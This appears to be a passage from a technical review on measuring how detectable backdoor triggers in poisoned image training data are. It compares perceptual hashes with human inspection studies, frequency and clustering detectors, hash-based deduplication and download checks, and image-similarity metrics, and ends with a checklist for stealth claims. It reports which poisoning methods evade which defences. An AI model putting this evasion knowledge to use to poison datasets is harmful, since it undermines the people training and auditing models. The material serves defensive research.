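The computer science students who took part know more about image classifiers than most people who sort pictures for a living, and some had already studied attacks like these. Liu and colleagues had planned to recruit workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They paid for 200 questionnaires as a trial, and the workers marked close to 50 per cent of pairs as different whether the two images were identical or had nothing in common. The researchers were probably right to drop the plan, but this left them with a narrow group of participants.

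The students also knew that they were looking for something. *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024) shows how much this can matter. It concerns images that hide a second picture, which appears when software shrinks the file. Fewer than 10 per cent of 78 participants noticed the manipulation, although it was exaggerated in every photograph they saw, and only two recognised it as an attack. In a quiz on picking out the attacked images, people who had just learned about the attack caught more of them than people who already knew about it, but also wrongly flagged more benign ones.

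Poisoned images are also much rarer in a real training set than in the side-by-side questionnaires, where nine pairs in ten contained an altered image. Suppose that a curator with no reference inspects 10,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, and flags images at the students' average rates. The curator would flag about 68 poisoned images and about 2,350 clean ones, so only about one flagged image in 36 would be poisoned. The curator might still notice the same square recurring, but faint noise would be hard to pick out from so many false alarms. Inspecting all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would also take about 46 hours at the median speed of the students who had clean examples, which was 66 seconds for 20 images.

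The way the images appeared on screen may have helped the students. Liu and colleagues enlarged the small images to four times their original size and put a white border around them, which makes a pattern of alternating pixels much easier to see than in a page of thumbnails. A careful inspector would probably enlarge them too. The researchers shrank the ImageNet photographs from 224 pixels across to 200, which can blur a fine pattern or turn it into visible bands. If they computed the hashes before resizing, as seems likely, the students did not see exactly the same images that were hashed.

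Viewers' knowledge of the attack can matter more than any of this. Nguyen and Tran (2021), who introduced the warping attack in *WaNet*, tested it on 40 people who had first learned how it works and what its effects look like. Each participant judged a mix of 25 clean traffic signs and 25 warped versions of them. The participants missed 38.6 per cent of the warped signs. Their overall error rate was 28 per cent, which means that they wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of the clean signs.

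The gap between those two rates is 44 points, whereas for Liu and colleagues' students it was only 5 points with clean examples and 9 with no reference. Part of the conflict may come from the images, since a warp is easier to see on a small round sign than on a large photograph, and Liu and colleagues averaged over six data sets. But the obvious difference is training. A warped sign has the same hash distance whoever looks at it, so no hash could predict both results.

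### Later tests with people

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between perceptual hashes and human detection of altered images. Studies since 2022 have either compared other measures with human judgments or tested, without using a hash, whether people notice new attacks.

In *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (2023), six observers saw photographs with added noise, each beside its original, and chose from two such pairs the pair whose two images looked more alike. One observer's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.92 with the combined scores of the other five. Established perceptual measures reached between 0.7 and 0.8, which fits Liu and colleagues' side-by-side results for LPIPS and SSIM, although the 2023 study compares individual images rather than averages per attack. The correlation between observers also suggests that the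 realistic ceiling for such a measure is about 0.9, because people do not agree perfectly with each other.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of whether people notice alterations without seeing the original. Each of 346 people recruited online rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by an evasion attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). None of the six attacks, three that change colours and three that use image generators, produced images that passed as real.

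One of the six was the hue and saturation shift that Liu and colleagues also tested. The real photographs in that experiment averaged only 0.92, just below "probably real", so some doubt about clean images is normal. The participants had passed a test for colour blindness and a short exercise in spotting edited pictures, so they were probably better at spotting edits than an ordinary viewer. Fazlija and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that automated measures predict human perception poorly, and criticise papers that rely on such measures alone.

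Some newer backdoors may be harder to see than those in Liu and colleagues' study, which all date from 2022 or earlier. Liu and colleagues judged clean-label poisoning to be highly detectable, with or without a reference, but *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports the opposite for its own attack. Annotators tried to pick out the one poisoned image in each group of five, with 200 groups for each of three data sets. They did no better than chance (one in five), even after being warned about possible triggers.

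With 200 groups, however, the margin of error is almost 6 percentage points, so annotators who could find the poisoned image a quarter of the time might appear to be guessing. Fazlija and colleagues warn against treating a failure to find a difference as proof there is none. They call an attack imperceptible only if a statistical test shows that the average ratings of altered and real images are within 0.2 points of each other.

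## Whether hash distance predicts detection by software

Computing a hash distance requires both the clean image and the poisoned one, and a defender usually has only the poisoned one. Wu and colleagues list the inputs that each of the 32 defences in their benchmark needs. Some need the suspect model, some need the suspect training set, and many need a small set of images that the defender knows to be clean. None needs the originals of the poisoned images, so none compares a poisoned image with its original, as a hash distance does.

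A small hash distance could still matter indirectly if alterations that barely change the hash also leave little for a detector to find. *3S-Attack* similarly infers in its abstract that minimising the distance between poisoned and clean images makes the attack harder for defences and people to detect. But the attack also takes separate steps to avoid unusual frequencies and internal features, which would be unnecessary if closeness to the original were enough. Tajalli and colleagues came closest to testing this directly when they compared ten attacks and found that a small trace in the image does not imply a small trace in the model.

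### Frequency traces

Photographs have little energy at high frequencies, so a faint trigger with fine detail can stand out there. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that uses this. It applies the DCT to the whole image and passes all the coefficients to a classifier, whereas pHash keeps only the lowest-frequency ones.

To train the classifier, they took clean images and made altered copies with random blocks, noise, shadows or a faint blend of another picture. They then tested it on published triggers that it had not seen in training. Half of the test images were clean. Across three data sets, the detector caught 98.5 per cent of the poisoned images on average. A comparison detector that used the pixels instead of the DCT did much worse:

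| Images | CIFAR-10, DCT | CIFAR-10, pixels | Traffic signs, DCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 90.5% | 1.4% | 92.6% |
| Translucent cartoon overlay | 96.3% | 30.9% | 99.4% |
| Faint high-frequency pattern | 99.99% | 56.5% | 100% |
| Clean images (false alarms) | 2.3% | 1.9% | 12.1% |

The false alarm rates in the last row follow from the accuracy and detection rates that Zeng and colleagues report.

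Across three types of trigger used in both studies, those with smaller hash distances were easier for software to detect. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the small square changed the pHash most and the noise pattern least. Zeng and colleagues' detector was best at catching the noise pattern and worst at catching the square. Three triggers are too few to establish a trend, and the two studies used different versions of them. But there is good reason to expect a mismatch between hash distance and detection, since the detector can use the high frequencies that pHash discards.

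Zeng and colleagues also made a smooth trigger with almost no high-frequency content. Their detector could not find it, even after further training on another smooth pattern. When they trained the detector on the new trigger, it was 82.5 per cent accurate on that trigger and caught 89.4 per cent of images with other, unseen smoothed patterns. Smooth changes tend to move the pHash more than fine ones, so an attacker who smooths a trigger to avoid this detector may make the poisoned image's hash less similar to the clean one's.

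The 98.5 per cent is probably too optimistic today, because newer attacks such as *3S-Attack* are designed to limit their frequency traces. The detector also raises false alarms. If a curator ran it on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them poisoned, it would flag nearly all the poisoned images but also about 1,100 clean ones.

The detector also needs suitable clean images for training. When it was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on traffic signs, it caught nearly all the poisoned signs but also flagged about 63 per cent of the clean ones. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies cut the false alarm rate to about 17 per cent, but the detector then missed more than half of the images with the cartoon overlay.

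### Clusters in the model's features

Other detectors use a trained model's internal representations of the images, and *3S-Attack* describes two well-known methods. Activation clustering takes all the images with one label, records how strongly they activate the model's internal units, and checks whether these activations fall into two groups. A class with dirty-label poison may split this way because the model classifies the clean images by what they show and the poisoned ones by the trigger. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the activations vary most and flags the images that lie far along it.

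A working trigger must change the model's output, so by the last layer the features of a poisoned image and its original must differ enough to give two different classes, even if their hashes are identical. It is less certain that this difference exposes the poisoned image, because a clustering method compares it with clean images of the attacker's target class, not with its original.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured this shift. They ran clean images through a backdoored model, ran the same images through again with the trigger, and averaged the features of each set. The direction of the shift is

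d = (μ_trigger − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trigger − μ_clean‖,

where μ_trigger and μ_clean are the two averages and the denominator scales the result to length 1. They then looked for other alterations that would push the features the same way. They tested four attacks, including a patch, an overlay and a warp, on three sets of small images and two network designs. Even after defences had cut the original trigger's success to the level of guessing, some alternative patterns still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

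These alternative patterns looked different from the original trigger but had a similar effect inside the model. How far one trigger moves the image is therefore a poor guide to how the model responds. However, a standard evasion attack found alternative patterns about as successfully as the search along d. Evasion attacks also work on models with no backdoor, so some of the 90 per cent may reflect a general weakness to such attacks. Abad and colleagues argue that the patterns do use the backdoor, because they shift the features in the same direction as the trigger.

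A defender could not calculate d this way without knowing the trigger. Practical detectors have to find an unusual group or direction without that knowledge, so they may miss a shift that is obvious to the researcher who planted the backdoor.

Some detection software examines the model instead of the images. Meta Neural Analysis trains a classifier on many clean and backdoored models, then uses it to judge a new model. Zeng and colleagues tested it on models with their smooth trigger and report an AUC of 0.078. The AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the classifier usually rated the clean model as more suspicious. After they added smooth triggers to its training, the AUC rose to 0.694, although the trigger and its effect on the images had not changed.

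### Training behaviour

A defender who looks for images that the network learns unusually fast could miss a small patch, which was the exception in Wu and colleagues' measurements of training error. Such a patch changes many pHash bits on small images, so the trigger with the larger hash distance would be harder to detect by learning speed.

When one in ten CIFAR-10 training images was poisoned with Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger, the attack success rate reached about 95 per cent within one pass through the training set, while the model's accuracy on the training images was still below 30 per cent. A trigger that is hard to detect from its frequencies may therefore be conspicuous during training.

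A network learns a trigger quickly when the same pattern appears in many images with the same label. Hash distance cannot capture this repetition, because it compares each poisoned image only with its clean original. If 500 images share one faint pattern and another 500 each contain different noise of the same strength, the two sets may have about the same average hash distance, but only the shared pattern gives the network a shortcut for predicting the label.

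### Predictions under perturbation

STRIP, another method that *3S-Attack* describes, blends a suspect image with other pictures and checks whether the model's prediction changes. An ordinary picture of a dog should become hard to recognise when blended with a ship or a truck. If a strong trigger survives the blending, the model keeps predicting the attacker's class, so a stable prediction suggests that the image contains a trigger.

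Entropy is a convenient measure of stability. If p is the share of blended copies that the model assigns to each class, the entropy is −Σ p · log₂ p. It is 3.32 bits when the predictions spread evenly over ten classes, and 0.29 bits when 95 of 100 copies go to one class and the other five to a second. A clean image can also have low entropy if its object is very distinctive, so the defender has to set the cut-off using images known to be clean.

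The result depends on how well the trigger survives blending, which the hash does not measure. For example, Liao and colleagues' two patterns had nearly equal hash similarities, but only the fixed one survived blurring almost unharmed. A detector that checks for unusually stable predictions under blurring might therefore catch the fixed pattern more easily, even though its hash similarity was slightly higher.

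### When a small distance helps the defender

Sometimes the defender has the original images. An attacker may leave them in place beside the poisoned copies, as in one of Liao and colleagues' scenarios, or republish a poisoned version of a well-known collection that is still available from its official source. The defender can then hash all the images and look for close pairs. A smaller hash distance makes these pairs easier to find.

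A set of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion pairs, so even a rare coincidence could produce many false matches. Suppose that pHashes were drawn evenly from all 64-bit strings with 32 ones. To get from one such string to another that is 2j bits away, j of the ones must become zeros and j of the zeros must become ones. There are C(32, j)² ways to do this, where C(32, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of 32. This gives 1 string at distance 0, 1,024 at 2 bits and 246,016 at 4 bits, or 247,041 in total. There are about 1.83 × 10¹⁸ possible strings, so the expected number of chance matches is

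1.25 × 10⁹ × 247,041 / (1.83 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 0.0002.

Real photographs match more often than random strings, because many share a simple layout. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Cretu and de Montjoye (2021) used PDQ and manual inspection to remove most of the true duplicates from ImageNet, then used pHash to search the remaining images, about 1.18 million, for matches. The second column of the table gives the number of matches that random strings would produce in a set of that size.

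| pHash distance | Expected by chance | Matches found | False matches on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.0000004 | 15 | 60 of 84, together with 2 bits |
| 2 bits | 0.0004 | 69 | 60 of 84, together with 0 bits |
| 4 bits | 0.09 | 489 | 99 of a sample of 100 |
| 6 bits | 9 | 2,950 | 97 of a sample of 100 |

This comes to about 540 false matches within 4 bits. At the same rate per pair, a set of 50,000 photographs would have about one false match. That is thousands of times more than random strings would produce, but still easy to check by hand. Traffic signs and other images that share a layout would probably produce more.

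The other hashes are less suitable for this search. With aHash, Jain and colleagues found about 59,000 matches at distance 0, but only one of the 500 they inspected was a true duplicate. With dHash, they found 6,184 matches at a distance of exactly 4 bits, and none of the 100 they inspected was a true duplicate. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) also concludes that pHash produces fewer false matches than aHash.

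*CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image data, treats near-duplicates and wrong labels as separate problems and includes 64-bit pHash to find the duplicates. A search for dirty-label poison combines the two by looking for near-duplicates with different labels. This removes most innocent duplicates, such as two photographs taken seconds apart, because both usually have the same label. It removes few chance matches between unrelated images, because two such images from a set with ten equally common classes have different labels nine times in ten.

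One pair with conflicting labels may be an annotation error. Subtracting one image from the other shows what changed. If the same pattern appears in hundreds of pairs, always with the same wrong label, that is strong evidence of a backdoor. Subtracting pairs whose labels agree may also reveal clean-label poison. If a public copy has different file names or order, pHash can first match each image to its original.

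Ordinary deduplication can destroy this evidence. *Double Trouble?* (2024), a study of duplicates in face data sets, recommends keeping one image from each group, after correcting for false matches. *MONET* keeps the copy with the highest resolution and aesthetic score. Neither rule is meant to detect poisoned images, so a cleaning program could delete the original and keep the poisoned copy. If it chose at random, about half the poisoned copies would survive without an original for comparison. The defender should therefore compare labels before removing duplicates.

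The search also fails if the attacker crops or mirrors the image in addition to adding a trigger. After pHash, *MONET* ran a trained network that found another 5.22 million near-duplicates. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, reports that perceptual hashes also miss many repeated scans of the same page because of noise and slight distortion. It also reports that hashes cannot match forms that share a template but contain different entries. That claim is doubtful for a 64-bit pHash, which discards most small print, so forms with different entries could well have close hashes. If they also had different labels, they would cause false alarms.

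### Checking downloads against stored hashes

A defender without the original image may still have its hash. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. The image at an address can change after the maintainers check it, for example because someone else buys the domain.

Carlini and colleagues (2023) call this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They identified images in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image addresses with captions, whose domains were for sale for a total of 1,000 dollars. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own local copy and trained a model on it. When they tried to make the model misclassify one particular picture, the attack worked 60 per cent of the time. These attacks did not use a trigger, but an attacker could plant a backdoor by the same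 route.

They proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each image, such as SHA-256, and that users discard any download that does not match. *Trainwreck* (2023), which presents an attack that lowers a classifier's accuracy, recommends the same defence. It warns that attackers may be able to add data to a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches the original's. That warning is probably too strong for a file the attacker did not create, since the practical attacks on MD5 require the attacker to control both files. Even so, SHA-256 takes little more computation than MD5.

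When Carlini and colleagues began, only two of the collections they examined, PubFig and FaceScrub, included cryptographic hashes. For each of these, only one of the six most popular download scripts could check the hashes. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six larger collections, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, added SHA-256 hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, a widely used download tool, but it protects only users who turn it on.

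However, the check also rejects harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared the Conceptual Captions images downloaded in 2018 with those at the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Strict checking would therefore discard about 62 per cent of the images still available. Most of these had probably just been resized, cropped or recompressed.

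A perceptual hash would keep more of them. But many harmless changes alter the pHash at least as much as a faint trigger does. The table combines McKeown and Buchanan's results for Flickr photographs with those for Liao and colleagues' fixed pattern:

| Change | Average pHash distance (bits) | Hash unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging by half | 0.13 | 94.0% |
| Faint fixed trigger on traffic signs | 0.32 | at least 84% |
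| JPEG compression at quality 30 | 0.34 | 83.9% |
| Shrinking to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 1.6 | 39.1% |
| Small watermark in a corner | 7.9 | 4.5% |
| Cropping 5 per cent from each side | 10.8 | 0.04% |

The photographs are much larger than the signs, so the rows are not exactly comparable. Even so, accepting only identical pHashes would let through at least 84 per cent of the poisoned signs. A limit of 4 bits would let through more of them and still reject most of the cropped photographs. No cut-off can separate poisonous changes from harmless ones when the poisonous changes are smaller.

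A perceptual check would stop an attacker from swapping in an unrelated picture, because the hashes of unrelated images differ by about 32 bits. But Carlini and colleagues rejected it as a defence because an attacker could adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matched. They leave more tolerant checks to future research. A cautious user could accept images whose SHA-256 hash matches and use the perceptual hash to sort the rest, but should treat images with close hashes as unverified rather than clean.

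Checking against stored hashes also requires the images to have been clean when they were hashed. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses cryptographic hashes to prove which data a developer trained on, but notes that this does not show that the data is free of manipulation. If a contractor poisons an image before the maintainers hash it, every later copy will pass the check.

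## What to report beside the hash

Image similarity measures can help support a claim about how the images look, because some of them capture the fine detail and colour that a hash discards. They cannot replace a test against real detectors.

### Measures that compare each image with its original

PSNR registers both because it counts every pixel of the full-size colour image, but it understates how noticeable a small mark is on a large picture. A 4 by 4 square that changes its pixels by 100 levels gives a 224 by 224 photograph a PSNR of about 43.1 decibels, close to the 44.3 decibels of the Carlini–Wagner noise, one of the two attacks that the students in Liu and colleagues' study noticed least.

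PSNR can also overstate how visible a change is. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) point out that it doesn't match human vision for blurring or for changes that move parts of a picture. PSNR did well in Liu and colleagues' side-by-side test, but warping was the only attack in that test that moved parts of the picture.

SSIM penalises a fine pattern more in a smooth area, where people tend to notice it more, than in a busy one, whereas PSNR scores the two the same. But many programs compute SSIM on a greyscale image, so it can miss the same colour changes that the hash misses.

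LPIPS tracked detection best when Liu and colleagues' students had no original, but it can be lenient towards patches, and so can SSIM. Abad and colleagues, who searched for alternative patterns that activate an existing backdoor, used both measures on the original triggers as well. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| White square of 3 by 3 pixels | 0.018 | 0.942 |
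| Warping | 0.007 | 0.943 |
| Translucent cartoon overlay | 0.019 | 0.495 |
| Input-Aware (a network generates a pattern for each image) | 0.236 | 0.014 |

The square and the warp have almost the same SSIM, although people notice squares far more often. The square and the overlay have about the same LPIPS but very different SSIM. A pHash is a useful addition because it changes a lot when a small square is added to an image of this size.

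LPIPS also relies on a neural network, which small, deliberate changes to an image can fool. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched for changes that raise LPIPS as far as possible without altering any pixel by more than 5 per cent of its range, or about 13 levels. Nearly all their test photographs then scored above 0.5, although they describe such changes as nearly imperceptible. An attacker could presumably search instead for a visible change with a low score.

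A colour-difference measure is the best complement to a hash when the trigger is a tint. It converts each pixel to three coordinates: lightness L\*, a\* (from green to red) and b\* (from blue to yellow). The simplest version, which dates from 1976, is the distance between the two colours:

ΔE = √((ΔL\*)² + (Δa\*)² + (Δb\*)²).

Equal ΔE distances are meant to look about equally different. People typically start to notice a difference between large, side-by-side patches of colour at a ΔE of around 2. The blue tint that barely changed the hashes lowers green by 10 levels and raises blue by 51, which shifts a mid-grey pixel (128 in all three channels) by a ΔE of about 36.

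An average ΔE can still hide a patch. If a 4 by 4 square on a 32 by 32 image has a ΔE of 60 and nothing else changes, the image's average is only 0.9. Papers should therefore report the largest values as well as the average. They should also name the formula, because later versions such as CIEDE2000 correct the 1976 distance for colours where it matches human vision poorly.

### Measures that need no matching original

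For their stealthiness comparison, Wu and colleagues combined SSIM with two measures that do not pair each poisoned image with its own original.

One is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. A trained network turns each image into a list of features, usually 2,048 numbers. For each set, the program computes the average feature vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. Then

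FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two sets with the same averages and covariances have an FID of 0.

FID can show that the poisoned images as a group differ from ordinary ones, but one conspicuous image among thousands barely affects it. It also needs many images. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, CIFAR-10 has only 50 poisoned images, far too few to estimate how the 2,048 features FID uses vary together.

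FID also depends on which clean images are used for comparison. Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned images with clean images of the attacker's target class. In dirty-label poisoning, this can mean comparing altered cars and dogs with clean aeroplanes, which gives a high FID even if the trigger is invisible. The FID between the same aeroplanes and the unaltered cars and dogs shows how much of the distance comes from the subject matter.

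The other measure is BRISQUE (blind/referenceless image spatial quality evaluator), which scores each image without a reference image. It subtracts the local average brightness from every pixel and divides by the local contrast. In ordinary photographs, the resulting values follow a bell-shaped distribution, which noise, blur and compression distort. A model trained on people's quality ratings converts the shape of the distribution into a score, and a lower score means better quality.

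BRISQUE scores an image without comparing it to an original, so it better fits a curator who has no originals. But it works on greyscale and doesn't model what belongs in a scene, so it can miss a tint or a sharp, well-lit sticker on a stop sign. It was also designed for photographs much larger than a 32 by 32 traffic sign, which has only 1,024 pixels for estimating a distribution. The clean images need scores too, since some will look poor before any poisoning.

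Wu and colleagues added scores for quality, noisiness, naturalness and realism from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Images from most attacks differed little from clean images on these measures, with two exceptions. Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger had a poor FID, and Input-Aware had low quality scores because nothing in its design limits how visible the pattern is. Wu and colleagues did not include a test with people.

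Different measures can also favour different attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, attacked networks that learn image features without labels and compared nine kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10. Four of them are enough to show the disagreement:

| Trigger | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' own | 0.963 | 35.9 | 0.0090 | 16.3 |
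| Xpro2 photo filter | 0.598 | 17.9 | 0.0443 | 35.1 |
| CTRL, an earlier attack | 0.903 | 32.4 | 0.0003 | 71.1 |
| Warping | 0.770 | 14.2 | 0.0743 | 98.1 |

CTRL has the best LPIPS of all nine but only the fifth-best FID. The photo filter has the second-best FID despite a low SSIM, perhaps because filtered pictures still look like ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained their trigger to do well on SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS, so FID is a more independent measure of it than those three.

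The PSNR of 14.2 decibels for warping is also hard to reconcile with earlier work. Liu and colleagues measured 33.6 decibels for their version, and the lower figure means almost 90 times the squared error. Either the two studies used very different warping strengths or one of them contains a mistake. It is therefore safer to measure every attack again with the same code than to copy scores from earlier papers into a comparison table.

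### Where the 0.5 cut-off comes from

Readers need a reference point to judge whether an LPIPS of 0.13 is small. Abad and colleagues use a fixed cut-off, saying that values above 0.5 are "generally considered perceptible to humans". Their alternative triggers all score below 0.29, and they describe these triggers as consistently stealthy.

For this figure, they cite Ghazanfari and colleagues, who attribute it to Laidlaw and colleagues. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, 0.5 is the limit set on how far an attack may move an image, not a measured point at which people begin to see a change.

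Laidlaw and colleagues ran a perceptual study on larger photographs from ImageNet. Participants saw a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then either an altered version or the same photograph again. They then said whether the two images were the same. Across about 14,000 answers, the average LPIPS of an attack correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with how often people noticed it. This is good evidence that LPIPS ranks attacks sensibly, but a correlation does not establish a cut-off for visibility, which Laidlaw and colleagues note may depend on the image.

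The scale behind the number also changed. Standard LPIPS is a weighted sum of squared differences, but Laidlaw and colleagues left out the weights and took the square root. A distance of 0.5 on their scale is therefore 0.25 before the square root, and adding the weights would change it again. Abad and colleagues' triggers score about 0.28 on Tiny-ImageNet, so it isn't clear that they fall within the original limit.

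Triggers that score below the 0.5 cut-off can still be visible, even if all those above it are. Input-Aware scores only 0.236 on CIFAR-10, but Abad and colleagues say that its triggers visibly distort the image. The white square is also below the cut-off, at 0.018.

The SSIM values for the alternative triggers are another reason for doubt. *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, uses the same three limits on how much any pixel may change. The table sets its averages beside Abad and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 models with the white-square backdoor:

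| Largest change to any pixel | RAID, LPIPS | RAID, SSIM | Alternative triggers, LPIPS | Alternative triggers, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.127 | 0.252 |
| 16 levels | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.127 | 0.236 |
| 32 levels | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.127 | 0.219 |

The two sets of images differ, but an SSIM of about 0.25 is surprisingly low when no pixel changes by more than 8 levels. It is also odd that quadrupling the limit had almost no effect. Perhaps the program scaled the clean and altered images differently before comparing them. If so, neither column is good evidence about the triggers. Readers given only LPIPS and a cut-off would have had no reason to check for this.

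The threshold at which people detect a fixed alteration also depends on the image around it, according to *Human perception in computer vision* (2017). A distance computed from a neural network predicted these thresholds fairly well overall, but its predictions were far too high or far too low for some images.

It is more useful to compare an image's alteration with harmless edits than with a number taken from another paper. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) gives an average LPIPS of 0.067 for its altered images, compared with 0.006 for a high-quality JPEG copy and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. By this measure, the alteration is about as large as a slight crop. The paper adds that some of the changes are visible on close inspection, and it does not claim that they are invisible. *RAID* similarly treats a low LPIPS as evidence only of low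 measured distortion.

### A small inspection test

An author who wants to claim that people will not notice a trigger should test this with human participants, using a task that fits the claim. To test whether the trigger is invisible, each participant sees the labelled original with two unlabelled images, an exact copy and the poisoned version, and picks the altered one. To test whether the poisoned images look natural, participants see one image at a time without its original and mark it as normal or suspicious.

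The single-image test must include untouched images, or a participant who marks every image as suspicious will get a perfect score. Half is a convenient share. Laidlaw and colleagues included identical pairs for the same reason, and participants called only 4.1 per cent of them different.

The display needs to stay the same throughout. Participants should see the saved files at a stated size, and if the program enlarges a small image, it should repeat whole pixels to avoid blurring fine patterns. Viewing time also matters. Laidlaw and colleagues' one-second exposures leave no time to compare two pictures patch by patch, so their test is easier to pass than one with unlimited time.

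Authors should also say how they chose the participants and what they told them about the trigger. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), participants first had to pass a 20-image quiz, with at least 70 per cent of their answers close to those of experts. Such screening removes careless answers and leaves sharper observers, which makes a claim of invisibility harder to support but more convincing if it holds.

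Suppose that participants in the two-way test choose correctly 58 times out of 100. Guessing would give about 50. A 95 per cent interval for the true rate, by Wilson's method, is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with p = 0.58, n = 100 and z = 1.96. It runs from 48 to 67 per cent.

The interval includes 50 per cent, so the result does not prove that people can see the trigger, but it does not show that the images are indistinguishable either. If people always choose correctly when they see the difference and guess when they don't, a true rate of 67 per cent means they see it in 34 per cent of trials. A curator who noticed one in three poisoned images would find the attack quickly.

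More trials narrow the interval. The same 58 per cent over 400 trials gives an interval of 53 to 63 per cent, which rules out guessing. Exactly 50 per cent over 400 trials gives 45 to 55 per cent, which would support a claim that people rarely see the difference, provided that the researchers chose an acceptable rate beforehand.

For the single-image test, report how often participants flag poisoned images and how often they flag untouched ones. If they flag 30 of 100 poisoned images and 22 of 100 untouched ones, the difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −4 to 20. Reporting only the 30 per cent would make the trigger look more visible than the evidence supports. If the report says only that the difference "was not significant", readers won't know that it could plausibly be as large as 20 points.

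These intervals assume that the answers are independent. If five people give 20 answers each, one person who works out what to look for can shift the result, so the real uncertainty is larger. It is better to recruit more people, show each person fewer images and use many different pictures.

A researcher with more time can test several strengths of the trigger and find where people start to notice it. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) sets the threshold at 75 per cent correct, halfway between chance (50 per cent) and a perfect score. If people guess whenever they don't see the difference, and half their guesses are right, then at that threshold they see it half the time. A trigger just below the threshold is therefore still seen nearly half the time.

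### A checklist for reading a stealth claim

- The authors say whose inspection they mean: a person with the original, a person without it, or a particular kind of software. Their evidence comes from the same situation.
- They name the hash, its length, and the library and version that computed it.
- They hash the saved files that a victim would load, and report the attack success rate for the same files and trigger strength.
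- They give distances for harmless copies and for unrelated clean images from the same data set.
- They show how many pairs fall at each distance, including the largest, and do not rely on an average.
- At least one other measure can register this kind of trigger. For a tint that means a colour difference, and for a fine pattern PSNR or SSIM on the full-size image.
- They say which measures they used to train or tune the trigger, and do not count those as independent evidence.
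- Any cut-off comes from a test with people, on similar images and with the same version of the measure.
- If they tested people, they state the display size, what participants knew, how often they flagged untouched images, and an interval for each rate.
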